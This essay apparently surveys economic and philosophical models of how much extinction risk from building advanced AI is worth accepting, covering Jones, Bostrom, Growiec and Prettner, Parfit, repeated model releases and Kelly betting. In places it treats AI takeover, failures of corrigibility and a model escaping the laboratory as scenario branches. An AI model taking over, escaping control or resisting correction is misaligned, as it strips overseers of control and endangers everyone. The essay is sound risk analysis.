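Jones's richer model returns to the one-off choice with two more realistic assumptions. Income grows by 2% a year without AI, so people get richer even if they refuse the machine. AI may also cure diseases as well as raise incomes, which could cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5% and double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones counts the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births.

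| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income, same death rate | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite income now justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of 1/7, because ordinary growth would eventually have delivered much of the same improvement. Going from 10% growth to infinite income adds little. At γ = 1 or less, infinite income would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers higher values of γ.

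Longer lives make a much bigger difference. At γ = 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%, and almost none of the increase comes from wealth. Without AI, the chance of dying and the discount rate together reduce the value of future years by 2% a year, so a constant stream of life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the reduction is 1.5% a year and the stream is worth about 67 years. People could then take a 25% risk and break even with no growth at all. For Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of about 46%.

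Unlike extra income, extra years of life don't lose their value in this model. Jones explains the result by saying that deaths from AI and disease are in the same units. Someone who avoids dying of cancer and someone who avoids dying in an extinction have both avoided death, and only the total number of deaths matters.

Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people's instincts would lead to stricter limits. Accepting the 25% limit depends on accepting that equivalence. The objection weakens the 25% limit far more than the 2% limit, because the higher limit requires that curing cancer can make up for a risk to the whole species. Like Bostrom's limits, it would also fall if weaker AI systems could lengthen lives without the danger.

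A lower discount rate can either lower or raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk. Jones tries a rate low enough that, without AI, the value of future years shrinks by only 0.55% a year. If AI brings infinite income but no medical progress, the limit at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because the value of future years then shrinks by only 0.05% a year, which makes the future worth 11 times as much.

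The 91% limit partly reflects the assumption that births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year, there is no discounting, and AI doubles their lifespan. The limit is then 50%, which is still very high, but the gap between the two figures makes any single figure from the low-discount version hard to use.

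### Other economists' and bloggers' changes to the model

The stopping model assumes that income stops growing once the AI is turned off. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden), assumes instead that income keeps growing at 2%. With utility close to logarithmic, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in the case where the change matters most, and in another case the AI is no longer worth turning on. When AI brings growth much faster than 2%, the result barely changes.

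Houlden also adds a six-month pause for safety research. The AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% annual risk, and the pause would cut that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases, the pause makes people slightly worse off, because it delays the growth. It helps only when γ is low and either people discount the future little or the risk falls by the larger amount. This seems backwards at first, since people with a low γ are the ones who care least about risk. But they are also the ones who would run the AI for decades, so they benefit longest from a safer machine. (An estimate of the best length of pause in the same post contained a coding error. The corrected code finds further cases in which pausing is worthwhile.)

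Gan models safety research in more detail, with a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and work on stronger models. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company did safety research first and then followed the full-speed timetable some months late, the risk would be 8%, even if the research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had over five years. Gan doesn't weigh the 8% against the 13% on one scale. By Jones's table, an 8% risk would still be too high at γ = 2 unless the AI also lengthened lives.

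The danger from AI may also arrive before the growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that economic growth is held back by "weak links", tasks that still need humans, so large gains have to wait until AI can do nearly all of them. A system good enough at software to attack a bank or a virology laboratory could do great harm long before then. If AI raised growth to only 5% while the annual risk was 1%, *g*/δ would be 5, which is below the present value of a year of life, so under the stopping rule it would be best not to begin.

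Another criticism suggests that the limit should be higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models that assume stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, growth can reduce the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster progress raises both income and the chance of survival, so there is no trade-off between them. This is a strong argument against freezing all technology, but it gives weaker support for building a particular machine with a 10% risk of extinction, because that machine would have to remove more danger than it added.

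*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), questions how Jones's model counts people. Jones lets AI reduce deaths but not raise births, which seems arbitrary for a technology that could make everyone rich. If AI brings infinite income and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the limit is 52%, compared with 30% in the original. If extra people add less and less to the total, as extra income does, the limit falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value declines. All of these versions have γ above 1, and the spread from 8% to 52% comes entirely from how much value they give to additional people.

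These models measure a good future by consumption, survival and the number of people alive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls them indispensable but objects that they leave much of a good life unspecified. An enormously wealthy world in which people have no say over their future would score very well by Jones's formulas.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter limits. They ask how much risk from transformative AI a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would tolerate. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

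Their scenarios branch at four points. Transformative AI arrives or doesn't (probability *p*₁). If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions or doesn't (*p*₂). If it takes over, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃). If they don't, it may still be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change (*p*₄), in which case it causes a disaster later. An AI that can make such corrections is "corrigible". The probability of doom is

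*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The paper's best outcome, called cornucopia, is a takeover by an AI that has good goals and can correct them. According to the paper, explosive growth requires a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down.

Separating the branches shows that p(doom) alone is a poor guide to whether a gamble is worthwhile. If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19% and the chance of cornucopia is 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and a 10% chance of going wrong in each of the last two ways, p(doom) is 15% and the chance of cornucopia is 65%. The risks of doom are similar, but almost nobody would think the two bets equally good.

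For their main results, Growiec and Prettner assume that incomes grow by 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% with one, and that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. They also try growth from 5% to 40% and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. Their preferred γ is 1.5, in line with most estimates of how people treat risks to their income.

| γ | Highest risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date |
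|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | 379 years |

In the right-hand column, a planner knowingly chooses a future that ends in extinction. With discounting, two centuries of great wealth followed by extinction can be worth as much as slow growth that continues forever.

The planner tolerates delayed disasters somewhat more than immediate ones. At γ = 1.5, and with a 0.003% chance of extinction at takeover, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that the AI cannot correct its goals and kills everyone 50 years later. If the annual danger instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner would refuse altogether. If it rises but levels off, it must do so below about 0.009% a year for the planner to accept.

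### Why their limits are so low

Jones accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner accept a risk of about one in 87,000, even though AI brings three times as much growth in their model. Most of the difference comes from an assumption about how well off people already are.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, the level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. That number looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, someone that far above subsistence already has more than 99% of the utility that infinite wealth could bring, so the planner has almost nothing to gain. These values also make a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For an average American, a year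 of life would be worth $17 million.

If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and everything else stays the same, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 16% at γ = 1.5 and 8% at γ = 2. The planner who refused the 10% machine at a limit of 0.28% would then build it. The paper's very low limits therefore require both ordinary caution about income and a value of life about 70 times higher than the one Jones takes from people's actual choices, although its conclusion suggests that caution alone is enough. Readers may think human survival deserves such a value, but they should choose it deliberately.

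### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to make cornucopia certain. They report figures only for log utility, because with a higher γ the planner would give up nearly everything or refuse to build the AI. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction after a century. Even if the chance that the AI's goals are bad and the chance that they can't be corrected were only 1% each, the planner would give up 25% in the main scenario.

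An 87.5% tax is less severe than it sounds because the economy in this scenario grows by 30% a year. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years and then keep getting richer. The size of the payment therefore reflects the promised growth as much as the fear of extinction.

Jones's estimates in the spending paper are lower and more useful to a government, because he allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending could remove the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from zero to 2% and the effectiveness of spending also varied. The best level of spending averaged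 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. These estimates place no value on future generations.

### Risking income and risking survival

Every limit in this literature depends on γ, which economists estimate from how people save, invest and work. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's caution about income may not determine how cautious humanity should be about its own survival. Someone might put their savings into shares, for example, and still refuse any bet on extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this area "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

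They give an evolutionary reason for people to be warier of dangers that strike everyone at once: someone who dies taking a risk alone may leave children behind, so natural selection should have produced less aversion to individual risks. They suggest that a higher discount rate can represent this extra aversion. That works for dangers spread over centuries but not for a one-off gamble. In their table, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% leaves the limit for immediate extinction at 0.28%.

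Changing the value of extinction itself is simpler. Jones sets it at zero, the same as an individual's death. If people thought the end of humanity was twice as great a loss as the end of their own lives, extinction would have a value of −6. With γ at 2 and their attitude to money unchanged, the highest risk worth taking for infinite income would then fall from one in seven to one in thirteen.

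## A threshold that counts future generations

One reason to treat extinction as worse than eight billion separate deaths is that it also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom's 97% limit leaves those generations out, and Jones counts them only at a discount. On the impersonal view, future lives count in full, even if the choice determines whether those people will ever exist.

Counting future generations usually lowers the threshold enormously. Suppose a machine would add 40 years to the life of everyone now alive, doubling the time they have left on average, while later generations would live equally well with or without it. If only the living count, the machine is worth building at any risk of extinction below 50%. Bostrom cautiously estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If they count too, and each would live 80 years, extinction would destroy about 8 × 10¹⁷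 years of life. The benefit is still 40 years for each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years, so the threshold falls to about one in 2.5 million.

### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

In his original puzzle, from 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills 100%. With today's population, the step from peace to the 99% war adds 7.9 billion deaths, and the step from there to extinction adds another 80 million. But Parfit thought the second step was very much worse, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If civilization's possible history were a single day, its history so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

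He expected two quite different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness of future people. Others, who care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the loss of future achievements in those areas.

Both groups can refuse the 10% machine without relying on a number like 10¹⁶. If the machine adds 40 years to each life, a person should refuse it if they think the whole human future is worth more than eight times the remaining lives of everyone now alive. If it gives everyone 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, the threshold rises to about 300 times the value of those remaining lives. Someone impressed by Parfit's billion years could easily value the future that highly.

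### Astronomical waste

The number of people who could live in the future can seem like a reason to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each might support ten billion people. On those figures, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling it. If future minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

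But Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

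The same reasoning applies when people can wait. Waiting a year loses a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, humanity should launch only when the risk has fallen to about one in 100 million. From a starting risk of 50%, that would take about 170 years. For the same case, Bostrom's 2026 formula, which counts only people now alive, gives a threshold of 19% and a wait of nine years.

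The one-in-100-million limit assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during those 170 years. If other dangers carry a risk of just 0.1% a year, they matter far more than the lost time, and the limit goes back up to about 1%, as in Binder's model.

It also assumes a delay rather than a permanent refusal. If people could never settle space without superintelligence, never building it would forfeit nearly everything Bostrom was counting. If success would allow a thousand times as many later lives as a future confined to Earth, the highest acceptable extinction risk in a now-or-never choice, by expected value, is 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9%. That is higher than Bostrom's limit for people now alive. The impersonal view therefore supports extreme caution only if humanity can have a great future without this machine or can build a safer one later.

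In 2003, Bostrom had already set out the main idea of his 2026 paper. He wrote that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die before the benefits arrived. He thought it unreasonable to put their chance of living to see the benefits below about 1%, and even a small chance mattered because the benefits could be so great.

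### Tiny risks and enormous numbers

If only living people count, the expected loss from Häggström's one-in-a-million risk is 8,000 lives. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, the expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive. Taken literally, this means that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of everyone on Earth, if later generations could somehow still exist.

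Few people think this way, even with some training. Coleman and colleagues gave one group of Americans a short course in expected value and told them to apply it. This group's median answer was that extinction would have to be 20% likely before preventing it became society's highest priority, compared with 22% in the untrained group.

The conclusions become much stranger if people settle other stars and minds can run on computers. Bostrom estimates that there could then be 10⁵² or more future lives. Häggström would accept a 10⁻³⁰ risk of dying in traffic, and he thinks that whenever he crosses a street, even his chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe is higher than that. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war. But if 10⁵² lives are at stake, a 10⁻³⁰ risk of catastrophe means an expected loss of 10²² lives, and anyone who acted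 on that calculation could never leave the house.

Staying at home might also start a catastrophe. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that if history is this sensitive to small events, any choice may be almost exactly as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. That balance may be enough to justify Häggström's crossing the street, but it doesn't hold for a machine known to be more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

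Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to find a better rule. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, because the final ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

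Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory favours giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, however large that prize is. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

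Maximizing expected value is reckless unless the value of an outcome has a ceiling. If the whole future could be worth at most 100 times the remaining lives of people now alive, the impersonal view's threshold for the 40-year machine would rise from one in 2.5 million to about 1%. However, a ceiling makes the value of helping people here depend on how well things have gone elsewhere. If distant galaxies already contained enough happiness, ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) raises a similar problem about events in ancient Egypt and argues that accepting long shots is the less bad option.

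Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should ignore very small probabilities. But any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each too improbable to count. A more careful rule ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01%. Someone following that rule would disregard a one-in-20,000 risk of extinction if humanity were otherwise safe.

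Tarsney shows that the risk of extinction from other causes matters here. If that risk is already 5%, the machine raises the total to 5.005%. Removing the worst 0.01% of outcomes from both options leaves the difference between them intact, so we can't use the rule to ignore the added risk. Tarsney describes another rule that would let us ignore it, but that rule leads to circular preferences. He suggests that people who dislike both extremes should accept that they have no settled preference between some gambles.

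Two other proposals weaken the role of expected value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance, which rejects an option only if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Considered on their own, a modest but certain payoff and a small chance of a vast one would usually both be allowed. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that people can reasonably set the formal theory aside when it breaks down, as it does with huge values.

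This dispute leaves a threshold of one in 2.5 million poorly supported, but it does little to justify building the machine at a 10% risk, which is far from tiny. Häggström now regards future generations as an "impractical detour" in the case against dangerous AI, since the people alive now could all be dead by 2030. He would be right if the interests of the living clearly favoured caution, but Bostrom's 2026 model suggests that they may not. In that case, future generations matter a great deal to the argument.

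### When refusing is dangerous too

The impersonal view becomes more permissive if humanity may well go extinct without AI. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise remove a 10% risk of extinction from all other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Humanity's chance of surviving is 90% without the machine and 95% with it. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should build the machine at any risk below 10%.

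The result depends on how much of the other danger the machine removes.

| Other risk remaining after success | Chance of survival if built | Chance if not built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 90.25% | 90% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 90% |

If the machine only halves the other risk, building it is barely worthwhile. A background risk of 10% is also rather high if it refers to this century. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for extinction this century, including extinction by AI, was 6%.

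Waiting may be better still. If the 10% risk is spread over a century, the risk over ten years is about 1%. If researchers could halve the risk from the machine in that time, humanity's chance of survival would be about 96.5%, compared with 95% if it launched the machine immediately. Even so, the acceptable risk need not be tiny. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

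Philosophers considered similar trades during the Cold War. McMahan (1986) describes someone who thinks Soviet domination would be better than death in a nuclear war. That person might support a policy that made war less likely and domination more likely, as long as the chance of domination did not rise by much more than the chance of war fell.

A belief in high background risk can also make people less willing to protect the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the fact that people value a future benefit less if they might die before it arrives. People who care about their descendants discount it less, because their children can enjoy it instead, but extinction would kill the children too. In the paper's model, if the population is constant and every generation counts equally, people discount the future at a rate equal to the annual risk of extinction.

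If people come to believe that this risk is 1% a year rather than 0.1%, the present value of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% of its full value to 61%. Long-term investments, including those in preventing extinction, therefore look less attractive. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which is that people who believe a measure will succeed can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

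That exception matters for AI, because a ban that worked would eliminate the machine's risk. The argument applies better to people who think humanity is doomed with or without the machine, since they have little future to protect and so less reason to turn down a gamble. Growiec and Prettner's case is theoretical, though, and they do not test whether warnings about extinction make people more impatient.

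### People who might never exist

Most of the 10 billion expected losses in Häggström's calculation are lives that would never begin. People who hold the person-affecting view object that merely possible people have no claim to exist.

The usual reply starts from the fact that large decisions change who is born. They affect when people meet and conceive, so different sperm fertilize different eggs, and eventually the population is made up of different people. Parfit considered a choice between two policies. The cheaper one would greatly lower future people's quality of life and kill many of them, but those people would never have existed under the more expensive one. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, choosing the cheaper policy wrongs none of them, as long as their lives were worth living.

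Parfit found this clearly false. On his "No-Difference View", the harm is just as bad as if the same people had existed either way. McMahan discusses the problem using climate change, where present emissions will cause droughts and floods a century from now. He thinks no sane person doubts that there are moral reasons to avoid causing them.

The reply refutes the view that future people don't matter because their identities depend on present choices, but it does not show that there have to be any future people. Someone can believe that whoever lives in 2200 deserves a decent life, and also that an empty world in 2200 would wrong nobody. The belief that every extra happy life improves the world also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

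Many people seem to want humanity to continue without wanting as many humans as possible. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, yet 78% of them thought human extinction would be bad. In Coleman and colleagues' research, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. These attitudes fit a threshold that gives the future considerable weight without multiplying it by 10¹⁶.

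### Thresholds for three kinds of chooser

The table below compares a selfish chooser, a person-affecting chooser and several impersonal ones. Each faces a now-or-never choice and maximizes expected years of life, with no discounting or risk aversion. The selfish chooser is an older person with 15 years left. A selfish person with 40 years left would have the same thresholds as the person-affecting chooser, which suggests that altruism towards the living does little to lower the risk people should accept. The impersonal thresholds vary far more, because they depend on how much the future is worth and what would happen to it without the machine.

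| Chooser | Assumptions | Threshold if success adds 40 years per person | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only the chooser's own life counts; 15 years left | 73% | 99% |
| Person-affecting | Everyone now alive counts equally; 40 years left on average | 50% | 97% |
| Impersonal, moderate weight on the future | The future is worth 100 times the remaining lives of the living; no other danger | 1% | 25% |
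| Impersonal, full weight | 10¹⁶ later lives of 80 years each; no other danger | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 74,000 |
| Impersonal, full weight, dangerous baseline | As above, but with a 10% risk of extinction that success would remove | 10% | 10% |
| Impersonal, full weight, limited baseline | 10¹⁶ later lives without the machine and 1,000 times as many with it | 99.9% | 99.9% |

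## When the gamble is repeated

The thresholds in the last table apply to a machine that humanity builds once, but AI companies release one model after another, and each release is a new decision. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release separately. If a 2% risk of destroying the world is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He writes that after "a few dozen releases", humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

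If the releases are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each to 1 − 0.98^(1/35), or about 0.058%.

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 | Releases until extinction is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
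| 10% | 65% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 16% | 39% | 139 |
| 0.058% | 0.6% | 2% | 5.6% | About 1,200 |

Aaronson was willing to accept a 2% risk in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. A single model would answer only a few of them, so it would justify only a small part of that risk.

The expected-value threshold of 1 − *B*/*V* makes this exact. If one release would raise the value of the world from 100 units to 101, the chance of surviving it must be at least 100/101. If the next would raise it from 101 to 102, the chance must be at least 101/102. The product is 100/102, which is also the minimum for a single machine that raises the value from 100 to 102. People who set each release's threshold by what that release adds therefore never accept more total risk than they would have accepted for the whole series. They accept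 too much risk if they instead apply a limit chosen for a large benefit to a small one.

### What surviving a release shows

The figure of 35 depends on each release carrying an independent 2% risk. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that a whole family of models is fatal, and that a fatal family would kill everyone at its first release. Surviving that release would prove the rest of the family safe, so the total risk would stay at 2% however many models followed.

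Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the developers' safety methods are equally likely to work perfectly or to leave a 4% risk in every release. The first release then carries a 2% risk, as before, but each harmless release is evidence that the methods work. After 35 harmless releases, the chance that the methods are flawed has fallen from 50% to 19%, and the next release carries a risk of about 0.8%. Viewed from the start, the total risk of the 35 releases is 38%, compared with 51% if each carried an independent 2% risk.

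This kind of learning works only if later models resemble earlier ones. Häggström thinks that past models have avoided causing a society-wide disaster mostly because they were not capable enough to seriously challenge the developers' safety tests. Surviving a model that was too weak to take over is little evidence that we would survive one that could. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if each release carried an 8% risk, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 35 of them unharmed.

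In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept that life's survival through three billion years of natural variation shows that such variation is safe. But they reject the argument that people can ignore a new global danger because it has not struck yet, since the evidence would arrive too late to use.

One release can also affect how the next is judged, which can increase the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses this problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Assessors often ask how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small additions can grow into a large total. If each of 20 releases raised the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack by a tenth, the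 risk would end up at 6.7 times its original level.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so the risk from releasing one continues every year that somebody can still run it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter limit on new releases. They consider misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely.

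### Double or nothing

Someone could accept a 2% risk of extinction at every release without an arithmetic error if they believed each model would make the world more than about 2% better than the last one left it. If humanity survived 35 such releases, the world would be about twice as good.

The economist Tyler Cowen put a much more extreme version of this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, and he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral towards risk. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double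 or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths would never interact, because otherwise people from the first might eventually settle the second anyway. On that assumption, he was willing to accept the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the players have to win all ten, which has a probability of 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.12%. The expected value rises because that one case in 840 results in 1,024 Earths.

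*flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the apparent paradox to people's intuitions. It argues that taking the bet is not paradoxical if winning really would make the world more than twice as good. This is a fair defence of playing any fixed number of rounds, but it works less well for Cowen's full question, because the game has no best place to stop. Each extra round raises the expected value, yet a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

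A player who maximized expected value would eventually stop if there were a limit to how good the world could get, though later than most people would want. If that limit were 100 times the world's current value, the player would stop after six wins, and would have only a 1.8% chance of getting that far. Someone with a person-affecting view would refuse the first round, because a second Earth would not benefit the people on this one.

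At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as willing to bet all life on Earth on a coin toss. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) set the remark beside his own exchange with Bankman-Fried. The fraud has made that exchange notorious, but it doesn't affect whether Bankman-Fried's reasoning is sound.

### Kelly's rule for gamblers

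Gamblers who can bet repeatedly have a well-known alternative to maximizing expected wealth. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion stakes whatever fraction of their wealth gives the highest expected logarithm of wealth afterwards. If the bet pays even money, the chance of winning is *p* and the fraction staked is *f*, the gambler maximizes

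*p* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*)

The best fraction is 2*p* − 1. At a 51% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 2%. Someone who maximized expected wealth would stake everything each time and, as *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out, would almost certainly go broke. Even at 99%, the Kelly stake is 98%. It never reaches 100% if there is any chance of losing the whole stake, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

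This safety comes with slow growth. In ten rounds at 51%, the Kelly gambler's expected wealth rises by only 0.4%, although even ten straight losses would take no more than about 18% of their starting wealth. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) sets out the usual argument for accepting such small gains, which is that in a long enough series of bets the Kelly gambler is practically certain to end up richer than anyone who uses another strategy.

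Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the rule to technology in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He was responding to Aaronson, who had cited the campaign against nuclear power as an example of harmful caution. Alexander agreed that technology in general is a great bet. Petrol, refrigerants and medicines have sometimes hurt people, but a world that had never tried to invent them would be far worse. He counted research that makes coronaviruses more dangerous as a bet that humanity had lost badly. Civilization survived these losses and could go on betting. But he argued that pursuing a technology that might destroy the world stakes everything, which a good gambler never does, even when the odds are excellent.

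This is a persuasive way to separate losses that humanity can recover from and losses that it can't. It is much less useful for setting a threshold. A gambler can stake 2% of their money, but nobody can stake 2% of humanity on a machine that would kill everyone if it failed. When the only choices are all or nothing, Kelly's formula rules out any machine with any chance of causing extinction, however tiny the chance and however great the benefit. It would rule out refusing as well, since humanity might go extinct without the machine. Both options have an expected logarithm of minus infinity, so the formula can't rank them. (Jones avoids this problem in his version of log utility by applying the logarithm to income and giving extinction a value of zero.)

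Taleb and colleagues take a similar position deliberately. They treat the harm of extinction as infinite, because it lasts forever, and conclude that no benefit can outweigh a genuine risk of it. They support this by arguing that someone who keeps taking small "one-off" risks of ruin, each for the same reason, will eventually be ruined. If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 risk, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 gambles. This is a strong reason not to keep taking such risks forever, but a weak reason to refuse a single one if the people taking it can stop afterwards or make each later gamble safer than the last.

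Kelly's rule doesn't refute Bankman-Fried either. Maximizing expected log wealth is the right policy for someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally. Bankman-Fried thought a second Earth would be worth as much as the first, so by his own values he should stake everything. The long-run argument for Kelly's rule doesn't depend on how someone values wealth, but it requires many repeated bets, and a single decision to build a superintelligence is only one. According to *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024), Kelly remarked that if the betting stops at a fixed time, the best strategy depends on how the gambler feels about "being broke or possessing a fortune".

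Developers can divide some AI risks into smaller stakes. They can release a model to a few thousand people, see what goes wrong, and expand access only if the damage is small. This is close to what Kelly would advise, and it suits dangers that grow with the number of users. It offers no protection against a model that could escape the laboratory and take over, because even the smallest trial of such a model would put everything at risk.

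### A budget for risk

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes limiting the total risk across the whole series of gambles. *What is existential security?* quotes him as writing that humanity needs "a strict risk budget" for its entire future. He thinks zero risk is impossible, but he wants humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep lowering it. If the risk keeps falling, the total can stay small even if the gambles never end. For example, if the first release carried a 2% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 4%.

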